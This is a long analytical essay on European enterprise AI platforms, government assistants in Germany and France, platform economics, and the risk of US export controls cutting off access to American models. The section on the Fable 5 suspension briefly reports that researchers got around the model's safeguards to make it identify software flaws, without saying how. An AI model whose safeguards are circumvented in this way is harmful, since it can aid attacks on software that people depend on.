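where q is the question's vector, d the passage's, |q| and |d| their lengths, and q · d the result of multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on fire protection at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one on parking spaces at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0. The platform can find the first passage even if the file calls the report a *Brandschutznachweis* and the official used a different word.

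The search also has to leave out files that the official has no right to open. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes how Amazon's platform, Bedrock, does this for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage. Bedrock first filters files using a copy of SharePoint's permission lists, then checks permissions against SharePoint itself. The second check matters if permissions have changed since the copy was made, for example because the official moved to another department.

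The next step is choosing a model, usually by a rule set in advance. Administrators can add models from Hugging Face, a public library, according to Aleph Alpha's *Overview* of PhariaOS. The platform can also use models in the customer's data centre and in the cloud at the same time, so that sensitive text stays on site while the cloud handles extra demand at busy times. A building file with names and addresses would presumably stay on the authority's own machines. The official also has some choice, because PhariaAssistant offers a fast mode without reasoning, a "Smart" mode that reasons, and a "Deep" mode for long research reports.

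In Smart mode, the model can use tools. Suppose the excerpts include a letter reminding the applicant to send a report, but not the report itself. The model can write a request in a fixed format to search SharePoint for it. The platform runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. PhariaEngine connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, but only to tools that don't require their own login. That rules out many of the systems an authority would most like to connect, unless someone builds a gateway to them.

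The answer includes references, and the official can click on one to see the passage in the document. This makes a mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent it. An answer could cite the reminder letter correctly and still wrongly state that the report had arrived, so she has to read the passage. Aleph Alpha's *Chat* lists some of the program's limits that she also has to know. When she uploads documents, the program uses only those attached to her latest question, has no access to their file names, and can't read scanned pages. A ministry with millions of scans would have to convert them first.

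Finally, PhariaEngine records which Skill ran and what it requested, and can send these records to the customer's monitoring system. If the applicant later sues, the authority may be able to reconstruct which passages the model received.

Aleph Alpha maintains and supports the software, but the customer has to provide the servers, set the permissions, install updates, watch for faults and manage the logs. An authority without the staff to do this has to hire consultants or rent a version that someone else runs.

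### Mistral's Studio and Forge, and Cohere's North

Companies use Mistral Studio, launched in October 2025, to build, control and improve AI applications, much as they use PhariaAI's developer tools. Mistral runs its own and other developers' models through one interface, and it also rents out GPUs in Europe, as its *Get in touch* page shows. A customer can buy software, models and computing power from Mistral, whereas Aleph Alpha expects PhariaAI customers to bring their own hardware.

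Mistral's Forge, launched in March 2026, lets a company change the model itself. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes Forge as covering every stage of training. A company can continue pretraining the model on its internal documents, train it on examples of good answers, teach it to prefer one answer over another, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for following company rules.

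Forge would be the wrong product for the building authority's question. A model trained on a file can't reliably identify the page a fact came from, and it goes out of date as soon as someone adds a letter to the file. It also can't enforce permissions. If a developer trains it on personnel files, anyone who can use the model may be able to extract their contents. Training is better for information that changes slowly and that everyone is allowed to know, such as a manufacturer's vocabulary or the style of its software. Many customers will need both.

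Mistral's *Custom model training* page advertises more than 100 custom models in production and more than ten AI labs set up jointly with customers. These are respectable numbers, but they also suggest that Mistral's own specialists do much of the work. *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* notes that Amazon launched a similar product, Nova Forge, three months before Mistral's.

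Cohere's North is closer to a finished office program. Staff use it to chat, search company files, write reports and automate routine work, and it connects to Outlook, Slack, Salesforce and SharePoint, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available*. It can run on as few as two GPUs, even on a network with no internet connection, which suits a defence ministry or a bank. Constellation Research's *Cohere launches North, aims to be an AI agent workspace* reports that, at the launch, Cohere planned to combine its own models with other frontier models. North overlaps a lot with PhariaAssistant, so if Cohere and Aleph Alpha complete their merger, they will have to maintain both or ask one group of customers to move.

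### Baden-Württemberg changes models, then suppliers

In 2024, part of F13, Baden-Württemberg's system, ran on an Aleph Alpha model and another part on a Mistral model. F13's design makes this fairly easy because summarising, chatting and searching are separate services, each with its own settings for connecting to a model. An administrator can switch the summary service to a better model without changing the others, as long as the new model accepts requests in the same standard format.

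Changing models still takes some work. Suppose the state keeps 500 test questions, and the old model answers 460 correctly while the new one answers 470. The new model might get 35 questions right that the old one got wrong, and get 25 wrong that the old one got right. Someone has to check whether those 25 new errors matter, and perhaps rewrite the instructions that worked with the old model.

The state later changed its supplier as well. Aleph Alpha says in a note added later to the 2024 announcement that it is no longer involved in F13. The state's innovation lab published the software as open source in July 2025 and continues to develop it, while Aleph Alpha built a separate product, Pharia Government Assistant. Baden-Württemberg remained a customer in some form, since its contract reportedly helped attract Cohere to Aleph Alpha.

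The chat in Aleph Alpha's *Pharia Government Assistant* runs on Meta's Llama 3.3. STACKIT hosts it in Europe, so officials' questions don't go to Meta. The German company set out to build a European alternative but now sells German authorities an assistant that uses an American model. This is consistent with Andrulis's argument. If customers can't tell or don't care which model answers a question about a building permit, the platform company should use whichever one is cheap and good enough.

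Other German authorities have made very different choices. The table is based on the *Vorstudie* (2025), an official comparison by ÖFIT, a research centre for public-sector IT.

| System | Where | Models in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KIPITZ | Federal government | About 50 on its own machines, with outside models possible |
| LLMoin | Hamburg | OpenAI's GPT models in Microsoft's cloud |
| NRW.Genius | North Rhine-Westphalia | Some on its own machines, some in the cloud |
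| F13 | Baden-Württemberg | Largely open to any model |
| AIGude | Hesse | Mixtral 8x7B, an older Mistral model, on five GPUs |
| MUCGPT | Munich | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in Microsoft's cloud |

Public bodies are in charge of all six systems, and anyone can download and adapt F13 and MUCGPT for free, which is bad news for companies that sell platforms. Björn Beck, who heads Baden-Württemberg's innovation lab, told Schrank in an interview (*Björn Beck*) that hundreds of public authorities have asked about F13. Andrulis moved from models to platforms partly because free and subsidised models made it hard to charge for one, and German governments are now giving away platforms too.

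### Licences, usage, engineers and chips

Platform companies earn money in four main ways, which have very different costs.

Sellers of enterprise platforms earn revenue from licences, usage fees, engineering services and renting out GPUs. A licence lets the customer use the software for a year or more. When the customer supplies the servers, the seller's direct cost is mostly support, so it keeps most of the price. Usage fees rise with the number of tokens or searches, but so does the seller's computing bill. For engineering services, the seller's engineers work at the customer's offices to connect the platform to old databases, set up permissions and build the first applications.

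The following invented figures show how the mix affects gross margin in the first year of a contract. Each engineer charges €1,500 a day for 200 days.

| | Price | Direct cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | €400,000 | €60,000 | €340,000 |
| Usage fees | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Two engineers | €600,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Total | €1,100,000 | €510,000 | €590,000 |

The seller keeps 54% of the total. If the engineers finish and leave after a year, the margin on the remaining revenue rises to 78%, but revenue falls by more than half. The company is therefore tempted to keep finding work for its engineers, and then it can't grow without hiring. Adding €100 million of engineering revenue would take about 330 more engineers, a third as many people as Mistral employs, while adding the same amount in licences might take a few dozen more support staff.

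In October 2024, Germany's Federal Employment Agency signed a framework agreement with Aleph Alpha worth €19 million (Nemitz, 2024). Framework agreements often set a maximum, so Aleph Alpha may receive less. Three months earlier, the German IT services company Bechtle announced a contract to supply Baden-Württemberg with data analysis and AI services for up to €6 million (Bechtle, 2024). A contract like this lets a services company earn money from a state's AI projects even if it has no platform of its own.

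Aleph Alpha's accounts look more like a services company's than a software company's. In 2025 it spent more on staff and bought-in services than it took in. Some staff were researchers, and the bought-in services may have included computing as well as consultants, so the accounts don't show the margin on its platform, PhariaAI. Even if that margin was very high, sales of the platform were not yet large enough to cover the company's other costs.

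### What it takes to repay a data centre

Renting out chips brings in large sums quickly, but the owner has to borrow or raise money first. Mistral's site near Paris, for which banks lent it $830 million, shows how narrow the margin can be. This assumes that Mistral repays the loan in equal instalments over five years at 8% interest and rents out all 13,800 chips for 80% of the hours.

1. The loan costs about $208 million a year.
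2. Running the site's 44 megawatts all year, at $80 per megawatt-hour, costs $31 million.
3. The chips are available for 121 million hours a year, of which customers pay for 97 million.
4. To cover the loan and the electricity, Mistral needs about $2.50 per chip-hour.

If the chips rented for $4 an hour, the site would have around $150 million a year left for buildings, staff and profit, but at $2 it would lose about $45 million a year before paying for buildings and staff. Chips rented for $2–3.50 an hour in 2025, and older ones usually get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, so renting the site out by the hour would be a big risk for Mistral. It can avoid much of this risk by signing a long contract at a fixed price, or by using the chips for its own models.

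In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent AI infrastructure from Mistral. New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) describes the deal as "multi-billion-dollar", but neither company gave the exact price or the amount of computing. Mistral said the deal gave it "greater visibility" to finance its computing business, presumably because a bank will lend more readily against a contract with Microsoft than against a forecast. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. It is also investing €1.2 billion in a data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, planned for 2027.

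Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft is paying for this expansion without taking new shares in Mistral, and that the arrangement revives old questions about sovereignty. Mistral will own the chips, but it depends on one American customer to repay its loans, so it is not fully independent of that customer.

### Why a platform is harder to leave than a model

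On OpenRouter, a programmer can replace one model with another by changing a line of code. Switching platforms is much harder, because customers build up database connections, permission settings, staff habits and small programs like PhariaAI's Skills around the one they use.

Suppose an authority has 40 Skills and needs ten working days to rewrite and test each one for a rival platform. At €1,500 a day, that costs €600,000. If the rival's licence costs €200,000 a year and the current one costs €400,000, the authority needs three years to recover the cost of moving, and it has to trust that the rival won't raise its price in the meantime. Changing the model inside the old platform might take 20 days of testing, which would cost €30,000.

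When it launched PhariaAI, Aleph Alpha promised "no vendor lock-in" and said that customers could use commercial or open-source models. The promise is fair for models, but Skills depend on PhariaEngine's own commands, so a customer that moves to another platform has to rewrite at least the parts that use them. Being able to change models may also make customers less likely to leave, because a customer that is unhappy with the answers can fix the problem by switching models.

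Lock-in should make platform revenue last longer than revenue from a single model, which can lose half its market share in weeks. This is probably the best commercial argument for Andrulis's move to enterprise platforms at Aleph Alpha. But customers know about lock-in, and large ones can protect themselves. Baden-Württemberg's F13 system was made of separate parts with standard connections, and the state kept it when it parted from Aleph Alpha. A buyer that insists on such a design from the start gives up little, but the seller loses some of its power to raise prices later.

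### Mistral's and Cohere's revenue

Mistral is Europe's main example of fast growth. Its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $400 million in the year to February 2026, and its target for 2026 is €1 billion. That target could refer to either booked or annualised revenue. If sales rose steadily from February's pace to an annualised €1 billion in December, Mistral would book about €650 million for the year.

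Mistral's valuation of more than €21 billion in September 2026 was at least 21 times its revenue target. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral says its €3 billion round is the largest equity round any European technology company has completed. Samsung led the round, and existing investors including Nvidia and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML took part. Mistral also says it supports more than 125 global enterprises, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

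If three-quarters of the €1 billion came from 125 such customers, they would pay an average of €6 million each. At list prices, the ministry with 2,000 officials would pay less than $700,000 a year for an assistant and file search. The large customers must therefore be buying much more, perhaps covering many more employees or adding custom models, engineers and computing. Some of them are also shareholders, as some of Aleph Alpha's customers were, which makes it harder to know how much they would have bought without a stake in the company.

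Cohere is smaller, with about $240 million of annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025. CNBC reported in February 2026 that its gross margin had averaged around 70%, far above the margins of MiniMax and Z.ai. Cohere runs much of its software on computers that the customer pays for, so it avoids much of the cost of inference. Its latest financing round was in October 2026, about six months after Schwarz Group promised to invest in the next one.

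### Whether platforms pay better than models

Z.ai offers the clearest comparison, because its gross margin roughly halved when it switched from installing models on customers' machines to selling tokens. Together with Cohere's 70% margin, this suggests that a developer keeps more of each euro when it sells software and support to an organisation than when it sells tokens to anyone. But Z.ai's revenue grew enormously after the change, and a business whose margin halves still earns more gross profit if its revenue more than doubles.

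Mistral's results don't show how much its platforms earn, because it also sells models, custom training and chips, and rarely reports how much each brings in. Microsoft's deal will make the total even harder to interpret. If Mistral reaches €1 billion in revenue partly by renting out GPUs, that will show a shortage of computing in Europe, which is good for Mistral, but it will be weak evidence of demand for Studio or Forge. Cohere also sells its own models together with its platform, North, so a customer may be paying mainly for the search, the model or the ability to run everything on its own premises.

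Mistral itself doesn't seem to think that a platform is enough. It calls frontier research "the foundation underpinning its infrastructure, products and sovereignty", and says that the €3 billion will significantly expand that research. A simple calculation shows when this could make sense. If owning a model saves a platform company a share s of its revenue R that it would otherwise pay to other developers, the saving covers the cost of the model when

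s × R ≥ F

If F is €250 million a year, the upper estimate for a developer like Mistral, and the saving is 10% of revenue, the company would need revenue of €2.5 billion for its own model to pay for itself through the saving alone. At €1 billion, it would save €100 million and be €150 million short. At a gross margin of 60%, €250 million of sales would cover that shortfall, so the model is worth having if a quarter of the €1 billion comes from customers who would not have bought from Mistral without it.

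That seems possible, because Forge customers want specialists who have trained large models themselves, and some buyers want a single European company to be responsible for the whole system. But the result depends heavily on how much a platform company saves by training its own model. A company that can run a free open-weight model on the same chips saves nothing, and would need over €400 million of extra sales. Mistral may also spend much more than €250 million a year if it tries to catch up with the leading labs.

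Legora avoids the expense of developing AI models by buying them. Its software for lawyers reads contracts, compares documents and drafts text. Investors valued the company at $1.8 billion in October 2025, and a year later it was raising money at more than four times that valuation. This is good evidence that a European AI company can attract a lot of capital without its own model. It doesn't show that Legora is profitable, and a seller of legal software also has to pay its model suppliers for every long contract a customer feeds into the model.

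Those suppliers can become competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic released a legal add-on for its assistant, and shares in established publishers and sellers of legal information fell sharply. Legora still has its customers' working methods, templates and trust. It can also buy from another lab if one treats it badly, but only while there are at least two good suppliers.

Finland's Silo AI was a consultancy that built AI systems for industrial companies. It also trained open language models for Nordic and other European languages on the LUMI supercomputer. The American chip maker AMD bought it in 2024 for about $665 million. Silo AI had around 300 employees, so AMD paid roughly $2.2 million per employee, which is several years of what a consultant could bill. AMD needed people who knew how to train models on its chips, because most of the industry had learned on Nvidia's. Silo AI's owners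 did well because AMD valued the team's skills far above its consulting income, but Europe lost control of a strong AI team.

### Competitors that already have the customer

Microsoft has an advantage in providing the building authority's search. If the authority keeps its files in SharePoint, Microsoft already stores them along with the permissions for each one. Microsoft says its search service also filters results by user and group, so permission checks alone don't set PhariaAI or North apart. An independent platform has to copy the permission lists and keep them up to date, as even Amazon does. Microsoft can also add AI features to a subscription the authority already pays for, without a separate purchasing process.

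SAP, which invested in Aleph Alpha in 2023, is in a similar position with invoices, orders and personnel records. It offers customers models from several developers inside its own software. A manufacturer that only wants to ask why a supplier's invoices are late has little reason to buy another platform. An independent company has a better chance of making a sale when the answer requires information from SAP, SharePoint and an old maintenance database, since each large software company benefits from keeping work inside its own products.

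The American labs also compete for the engineering work. OpenAI and Anthropic place their own engineers with large customers and can afford to charge little for them. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year and the lab keeps half of its token revenue after serving costs. If her work leads the customer to buy an extra $600,000 of tokens a year, the lab recovers her cost without charging for her time. A platform company whose customers run open-weight models on their own machines gets no token revenue, so it has to charge for the engineer or recover her cost through licences. Andrulis saw the same problem with models.

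European platform companies still have customers that these competitors find hard to serve, such as an armed force that wants no internet connection or an authority that won't put its files under American jurisdiction. Outside that group, Mistral increasingly reaches customers through its competitors. Under the July deal, Microsoft will offer Mistral's models in Copilot, its office assistant. This gives Mistral's models a much larger market, but the customer's files, permissions and subscription stay with Microsoft.

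## What European control is worth, and whether access can be cut off

On 16 June 2026 the French government launched an AI assistant for state employees, developed with Mistral. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu wanted to avoid depending on foreign powers' tools and to protect the state's data, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain"* (2026). Four days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models.

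The launch is evidence about whether customers will pay for European control, which limits what an investor can earn from it. Foreign models may also carry a risk that isn't reflected in their prices, and the order is evidence about whether they do. If so, customers may be paying too little for control, and governments would have a reason to pay the rest.

### French officials and their assistant

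The French government's digital directorate, DINUM, first agreed with Mistral to test its closed models until June 2026 on servers run with Outscale, a French cloud company (DINUM, 2025). The servers had to meet SecNumCloud, a French security standard that also caps non-EU ownership of the cloud provider at 24% per owner and 39% in total.

About 10,000 officials received licences. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), the government's own evaluation, covers testers in the economic, finance and justice ministries. Of these testers, 75% found the assistant useful for their job, and 56% said they used foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work because of it. But 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better.

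The evaluators also had about 30 volunteers write one text with the assistant and another without it. With the assistant, they summarised a six-page document in 28 minutes instead of 33, and two independent markers gave the summaries 1.3 more points out of 20. The evaluators warn against generalising from so few people. Staff in senior grades made up 86% of the wider sample, so it provides little evidence about clerks.

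Many officials would probably have picked ChatGPT themselves, but the government chose for them. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the government has forbidden such tools. This gives Mistral steadier demand than an open market would, where customers leave as soon as a better model appears. A ban is hard to enforce, though. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 40% of local authority staff used AI tools without permission.

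### How much governments have spent

Cunéo and colleagues, who work for three French state inspectorates, also report that between 2023 and 2025 DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI, the ministries €26.2 million and the employment agency France Travail €18.7 million. The total is about €18 million a year for AI of every kind, from any supplier, which is less than 2% of Mistral's revenue target for 2026.

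In September 2026 the government signed a further contract with Mistral, worth €6 million over 2026 and 2027. *Après le piratage des impôts, des ingénieurs de Mistral vont s'installer* (Bada, 2026) reports that Mistral will send engineers into ministries to work on cybersecurity, overloaded courts and fraud. Hackers had exposed the tax data of 678,000 people and businesses that summer. At €1,500 per engineer per day, the contract would pay for about ten engineers for two years.

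The contract is only partly evidence of demand for a European model. It isn't exclusive, the government had not yet decided which models to use, and Mistral's servers also offer the Chinese model GLM-5.2. France was certainly paying for European engineers and probably for European hosting.

Sources differ on how many people can use the assistant. Boursorama's *L'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026) gives about one million, while Bada gives two million. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* argues that a domestic AI industry could build a business on a guaranteed buyer of that size. At Mistral's list price for teams, a million users would bring in $300 million a year. To pay that, France would have to spend about 17 times as much on AI as it did in 2023–2025, so it presumably pays far less per person. Most of the €655 million in The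 Next Web's headline is support for research, computing and companies, not payment for a product.

Other French buyers have chosen Mistral. The defence ministry's framework agreement covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the nuclear research agency CEA, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. La Banque Postale, a state-owned bank, planned to give Mistral's assistant to a first 5,000 employees in 2026, according to IPC's *La Banque Postale signs a strategic partnership* (2026). That would cost $1.5 million a year at list prices. Both buyers belong to the state, so their purchases are weak evidence of what private companies would pay.

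German authorities seem to care more about where a model runs than about who made it. Hamburg and Munich use OpenAI's models, and even Aleph Alpha's government assistant runs on Llama. The Federal Employment Agency is paying Aleph Alpha for a platform that can run any company's model. The German government has promised to be an anchor customer for the merged company, but that promise won't count as demand until the government places orders.

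### The premium for sovereign cloud services

There are published price premiums for sovereign cloud services, but not for sovereign models. Brandsit's *The European cloud after the summer holidays* cites a European Commission analysis that puts the cloud premium at 10–30% over standard services. Six services from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, cost an average of 15% more in the sovereign version than in the ordinary Frankfurt region. BCG, a consultancy, reports a premium of 10–20% for Google's sovereign cloud services.

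The research firm Gartner forecasts that customers will spend $80.4 billion on sovereign cloud infrastructure worldwide in 2026, 36% more than in 2025, according to ITdaily's *Global sovereign cloud market grows, Europe on track for second place*. But some of that money goes to American companies, which charge extra for isolated data centres and vetted staff.

European ownership doesn't seem to earn a premium by itself. According to *Cheaper, Actually* (2026), a commentator's price comparison, a basic virtual machine from a European provider typically costs between a third and a tenth of what American providers charge. AWS customers are paying to keep hundreds of familiar services, while someone renting a bare machine can go wherever it is cheapest.

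A similar premium for a European model would help its developer a great deal. In the earlier example, a developer with a €300 million model faced a host that sold an equally good open-weight model for 35 cents per million tokens. Serving a million tokens cost 30 cents.

| Premium over the free model | Price per million tokens | Gross margin | Annual sales needed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 cents | 14% | €3.9 billion |
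| 10% | 38.5 cents | 22% | €2.5 billion |
| 15% | 40.3 cents | 25% | €2.2 billion |
| 30% | 45.5 cents | 34% | €1.6 billion |

A 15% premium almost halves the sales the developer needs, because nearly all of the extra price is profit. But even with a 30% premium, it would need sales of about 90 times what the French state was spending on AI each year. Governments alone can't support such a developer unless they buy far more.

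### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The investor behind Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* wrote in June 2026 that Europeans rent their intelligence from a landlord who can cut them off. The essay's main example is the order to Anthropic, which is also the suspension that Arthur Mensch cites in his argument about dependence. The company's statements and press reports confirm the order and give these dates:

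- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners.
- **12 June.** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.
- **26 June.** The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
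- **30 June.** The Commerce Department lifted the controls.
- **1 July.** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

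The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. By Anthropic's own account, the problem was narrow and weaker models on public sale could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

American export law also covers "deemed exports", the sharing of controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Sharing the technology with a German engineer in California therefore counted as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

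The letter that ended the controls said exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

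So access can be cut off, and a supplier may have no time to warn its customers. But the episode is weak evidence of how much damage a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. The most exposed customers were probably those whose software switched to the newest model automatically. Nationality still mattered for security work as the controls eased, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

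### Access can end without an order

The US government can also restrict access by asking a developer to do it voluntarily. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that same month and delayed the full public launch. President Trump had just signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Because the scheme is voluntary, a European customer whose access is delayed has no binding order to challenge.

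Developers also hold models back on their own initiative. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly because of its hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two months later the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards. In August Anthropic described a stronger "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company considered it exploratory and had no plans to release it.

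Keeping the best models inside the labs could become normal. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

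If labs stopped selling access to their best models, the case for using models made elsewhere would weaken, because Europeans couldn't buy or distil them. One idea in Mills's report is that the labs would sell products built with these models in fields like science and office software. A European software company would then compete against a supplier that kept the better model for itself. But American software companies would have the same problem, and a European developer that reached this level might also find its model too dangerous to release.

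Ordinary terms of service can also shut customers out. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A hospital whose rules forbid this can't use the model, even if the US government allows access.

The CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction, threatens confidentiality more than access. A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, but a model normally has to process unencrypted text. The safest option is to run the model on machines that no American company controls. A ministry can do that with Llama or a Chinese model, so the law is a good reason to buy European hosting but not to build a European model. Cunéo and colleagues similarly recommend sovereign infrastructure for sensitive data and more flexible arrangements for the rest.

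### The expected cost of an interruption

A fallback is worth paying for if

q × (L₀ − L₁) > K

where q is the yearly chance of losing access, L₀ the loss without a fallback, L₁ the loss with one and K the fallback's yearly cost.

Suppose all American models became unavailable in Europe. An unprepared organisation might need 60 days to choose, test and connect a replacement, while one that had rehearsed the switch might need two days. The ministry's 2,000 officials each save one hour a week with AI, worth about €9,700 a day in total. A bank that relies on AI to catch fraud loses €500,000 for each day without it. The example uses a q of 2%, which is a guess, because the only order so far covered two models for less than three weeks.

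| | Ministry | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over 60 days | €580,000 | €30 million |
| Loss over two days | €20,000 | €1 million |
| Expected saving per year, at 2% | €11,000 | €580,000 |
| Yearly cost of rehearsing the switch | €30,000 | €200,000 (assumed) |
| Chance at which rehearsing pays | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The bank should clearly rehearse for a cut-off. The ministry should do so only if it thinks a cut-off is fairly likely, or if it also values being able to change models when a better or cheaper one appears.

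The ministry could instead use a European model all the time. A 15% premium on its $40,000 token bill would cost $6,000, less than the expected saving. But the assistant saves about €3 million of staff time a year, so a model 1% less useful would cost the ministry €30,000 a year. Even if the chance of a cut-off were 20% a year, avoiding one would be worth less than 4% of the model's usefulness. Roughly the same is true of the bank. Given that 57% of the French testers thought other tools met their needs better, most organisations would do better to use the best model available and keep a fallback.

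This calculation covers a single customer, but a cut-off would hit all of Europe on the same day, and everyone would want the same European chips at once. Mistral hopes to have about a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 computing power by 2027. Chips would be scarce, so the bank's two-day switch might take weeks unless the bank had reserved capacity beforehand.

### Comparing the fallbacks

A platform that can switch models is the cheapest protection, and it would have been enough in June, when customers could move to an older Claude model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check any replacement against their own data rules and customer contracts before rerouting work, so it helps to do this in advance. Having three American suppliers protects a company against trouble at one of them, but not against an order that covers all three.

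Downloaded open weights still work if every foreign supplier cuts off access. A server that can run Large 4 costs $140,000–245,000 a year to rent. If the stored model is a fifth less useful to the bank than the one it lost, the bank loses €5.8 million over the 58 days it would otherwise have no model, and the expected yearly saving from having the stored model falls from €580,000 to €464,000. The server is still worth renting for the bank. It isn't for the ministry, which would save only about €9,000, though several ministries could share one.

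Air Street Press objects that building on Chinese weights trades "one dependency for a thornier one". This is a serious objection to relying on Chinese models for years, but a much weaker one to keeping an emergency copy, since the Chinese developer can't withdraw it. The bank would still have to test the model for hidden behaviour before any emergency arose.

A European frontier model would be the most complete fallback but by far the most expensive. If it were as good as the American model the bank had lost, it would save the bank €116,000 a year more than the stored weights would. It would take about 2,150 such banks to justify spending even €250 million a year, the upper estimate for a developer like Mistral, and matching the American frontier would cost much more.

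This probably undervalues a European model in two ways. Stored weights become outdated, so after a year or two without access, a model that someone in Europe was still improving would be worth a lot more. A good alternative could also reduce the chance of a cut-off, because a threat to withdraw American models would achieve less. That is the essay's best argument, and it requires only a model good enough to make a cut-off "survivable rather than catastrophic". Large 4 may already be good enough for searching files, but it may not be for defending a power grid against attackers with stronger models.

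Diplomacy might lower the risk more cheaply. Within a week of the June order, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to regain access, according to Air Street Press. Such a scheme could work well for years, but it would depend on the same government that issued the order.

### Chips and owners

Mistral depends on Nvidia for its chips, and American export rules can apply even to goods made abroad with American technology. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to 17 EU countries, including Poland, while exempting France and Germany. The next administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Unlike a model that runs in California, a chip already in a French data centre would keep working after an export ban, so Mistral could keep serving Large 4 and train successors until its chips wore out or became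 too slow to compete. The ban would harm Mistral gradually over years, whereas the order to Anthropic took effect in one evening.

Foreign shareholders pose a different risk. Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026, and Nvidia took part. The Dutch company ASML had led the previous round, in September 2025, and the American funds Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst led earlier ones. A minority shareholder can't switch off a model, and an order to an American fund would not oblige a French company to stop serving its customers. Investors could still press for a sale to an American buyer, but their power to do so depends on voting and veto rights that Mistral has not published. The French state has a little influence through the indirect stake held by its investment bank, Bpifrance. It could also extend SecNumCloud's ownership limits from cloud companies to model suppliers.

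Cohere's planned headquarters in Toronto and Berlin would put the merged company partly under Canadian law. The June order treated Canadians, like Germans, as foreign nationals, so Canada has its own reasons to want an independent supplier. But Cohere also does business in the United States, which could make data it controls subject to the CLOUD Act. German customers can avoid most of that exposure by running Cohere's software on their own machines. Any protection against a future sale depends on the safeguards promised in the merger.

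A European supplier such as Mistral could also raise prices, go out of business or retire a model that a ministry relied on. Bada quotes France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, as saying, "If European AI comes down to Mistral, then we are doomed." Cunéo and colleagues want standard contract clauses that let the state keep its data and skills and take back control of a system from any supplier, and a ministry needs those clauses with Mistral as much as with OpenAI.
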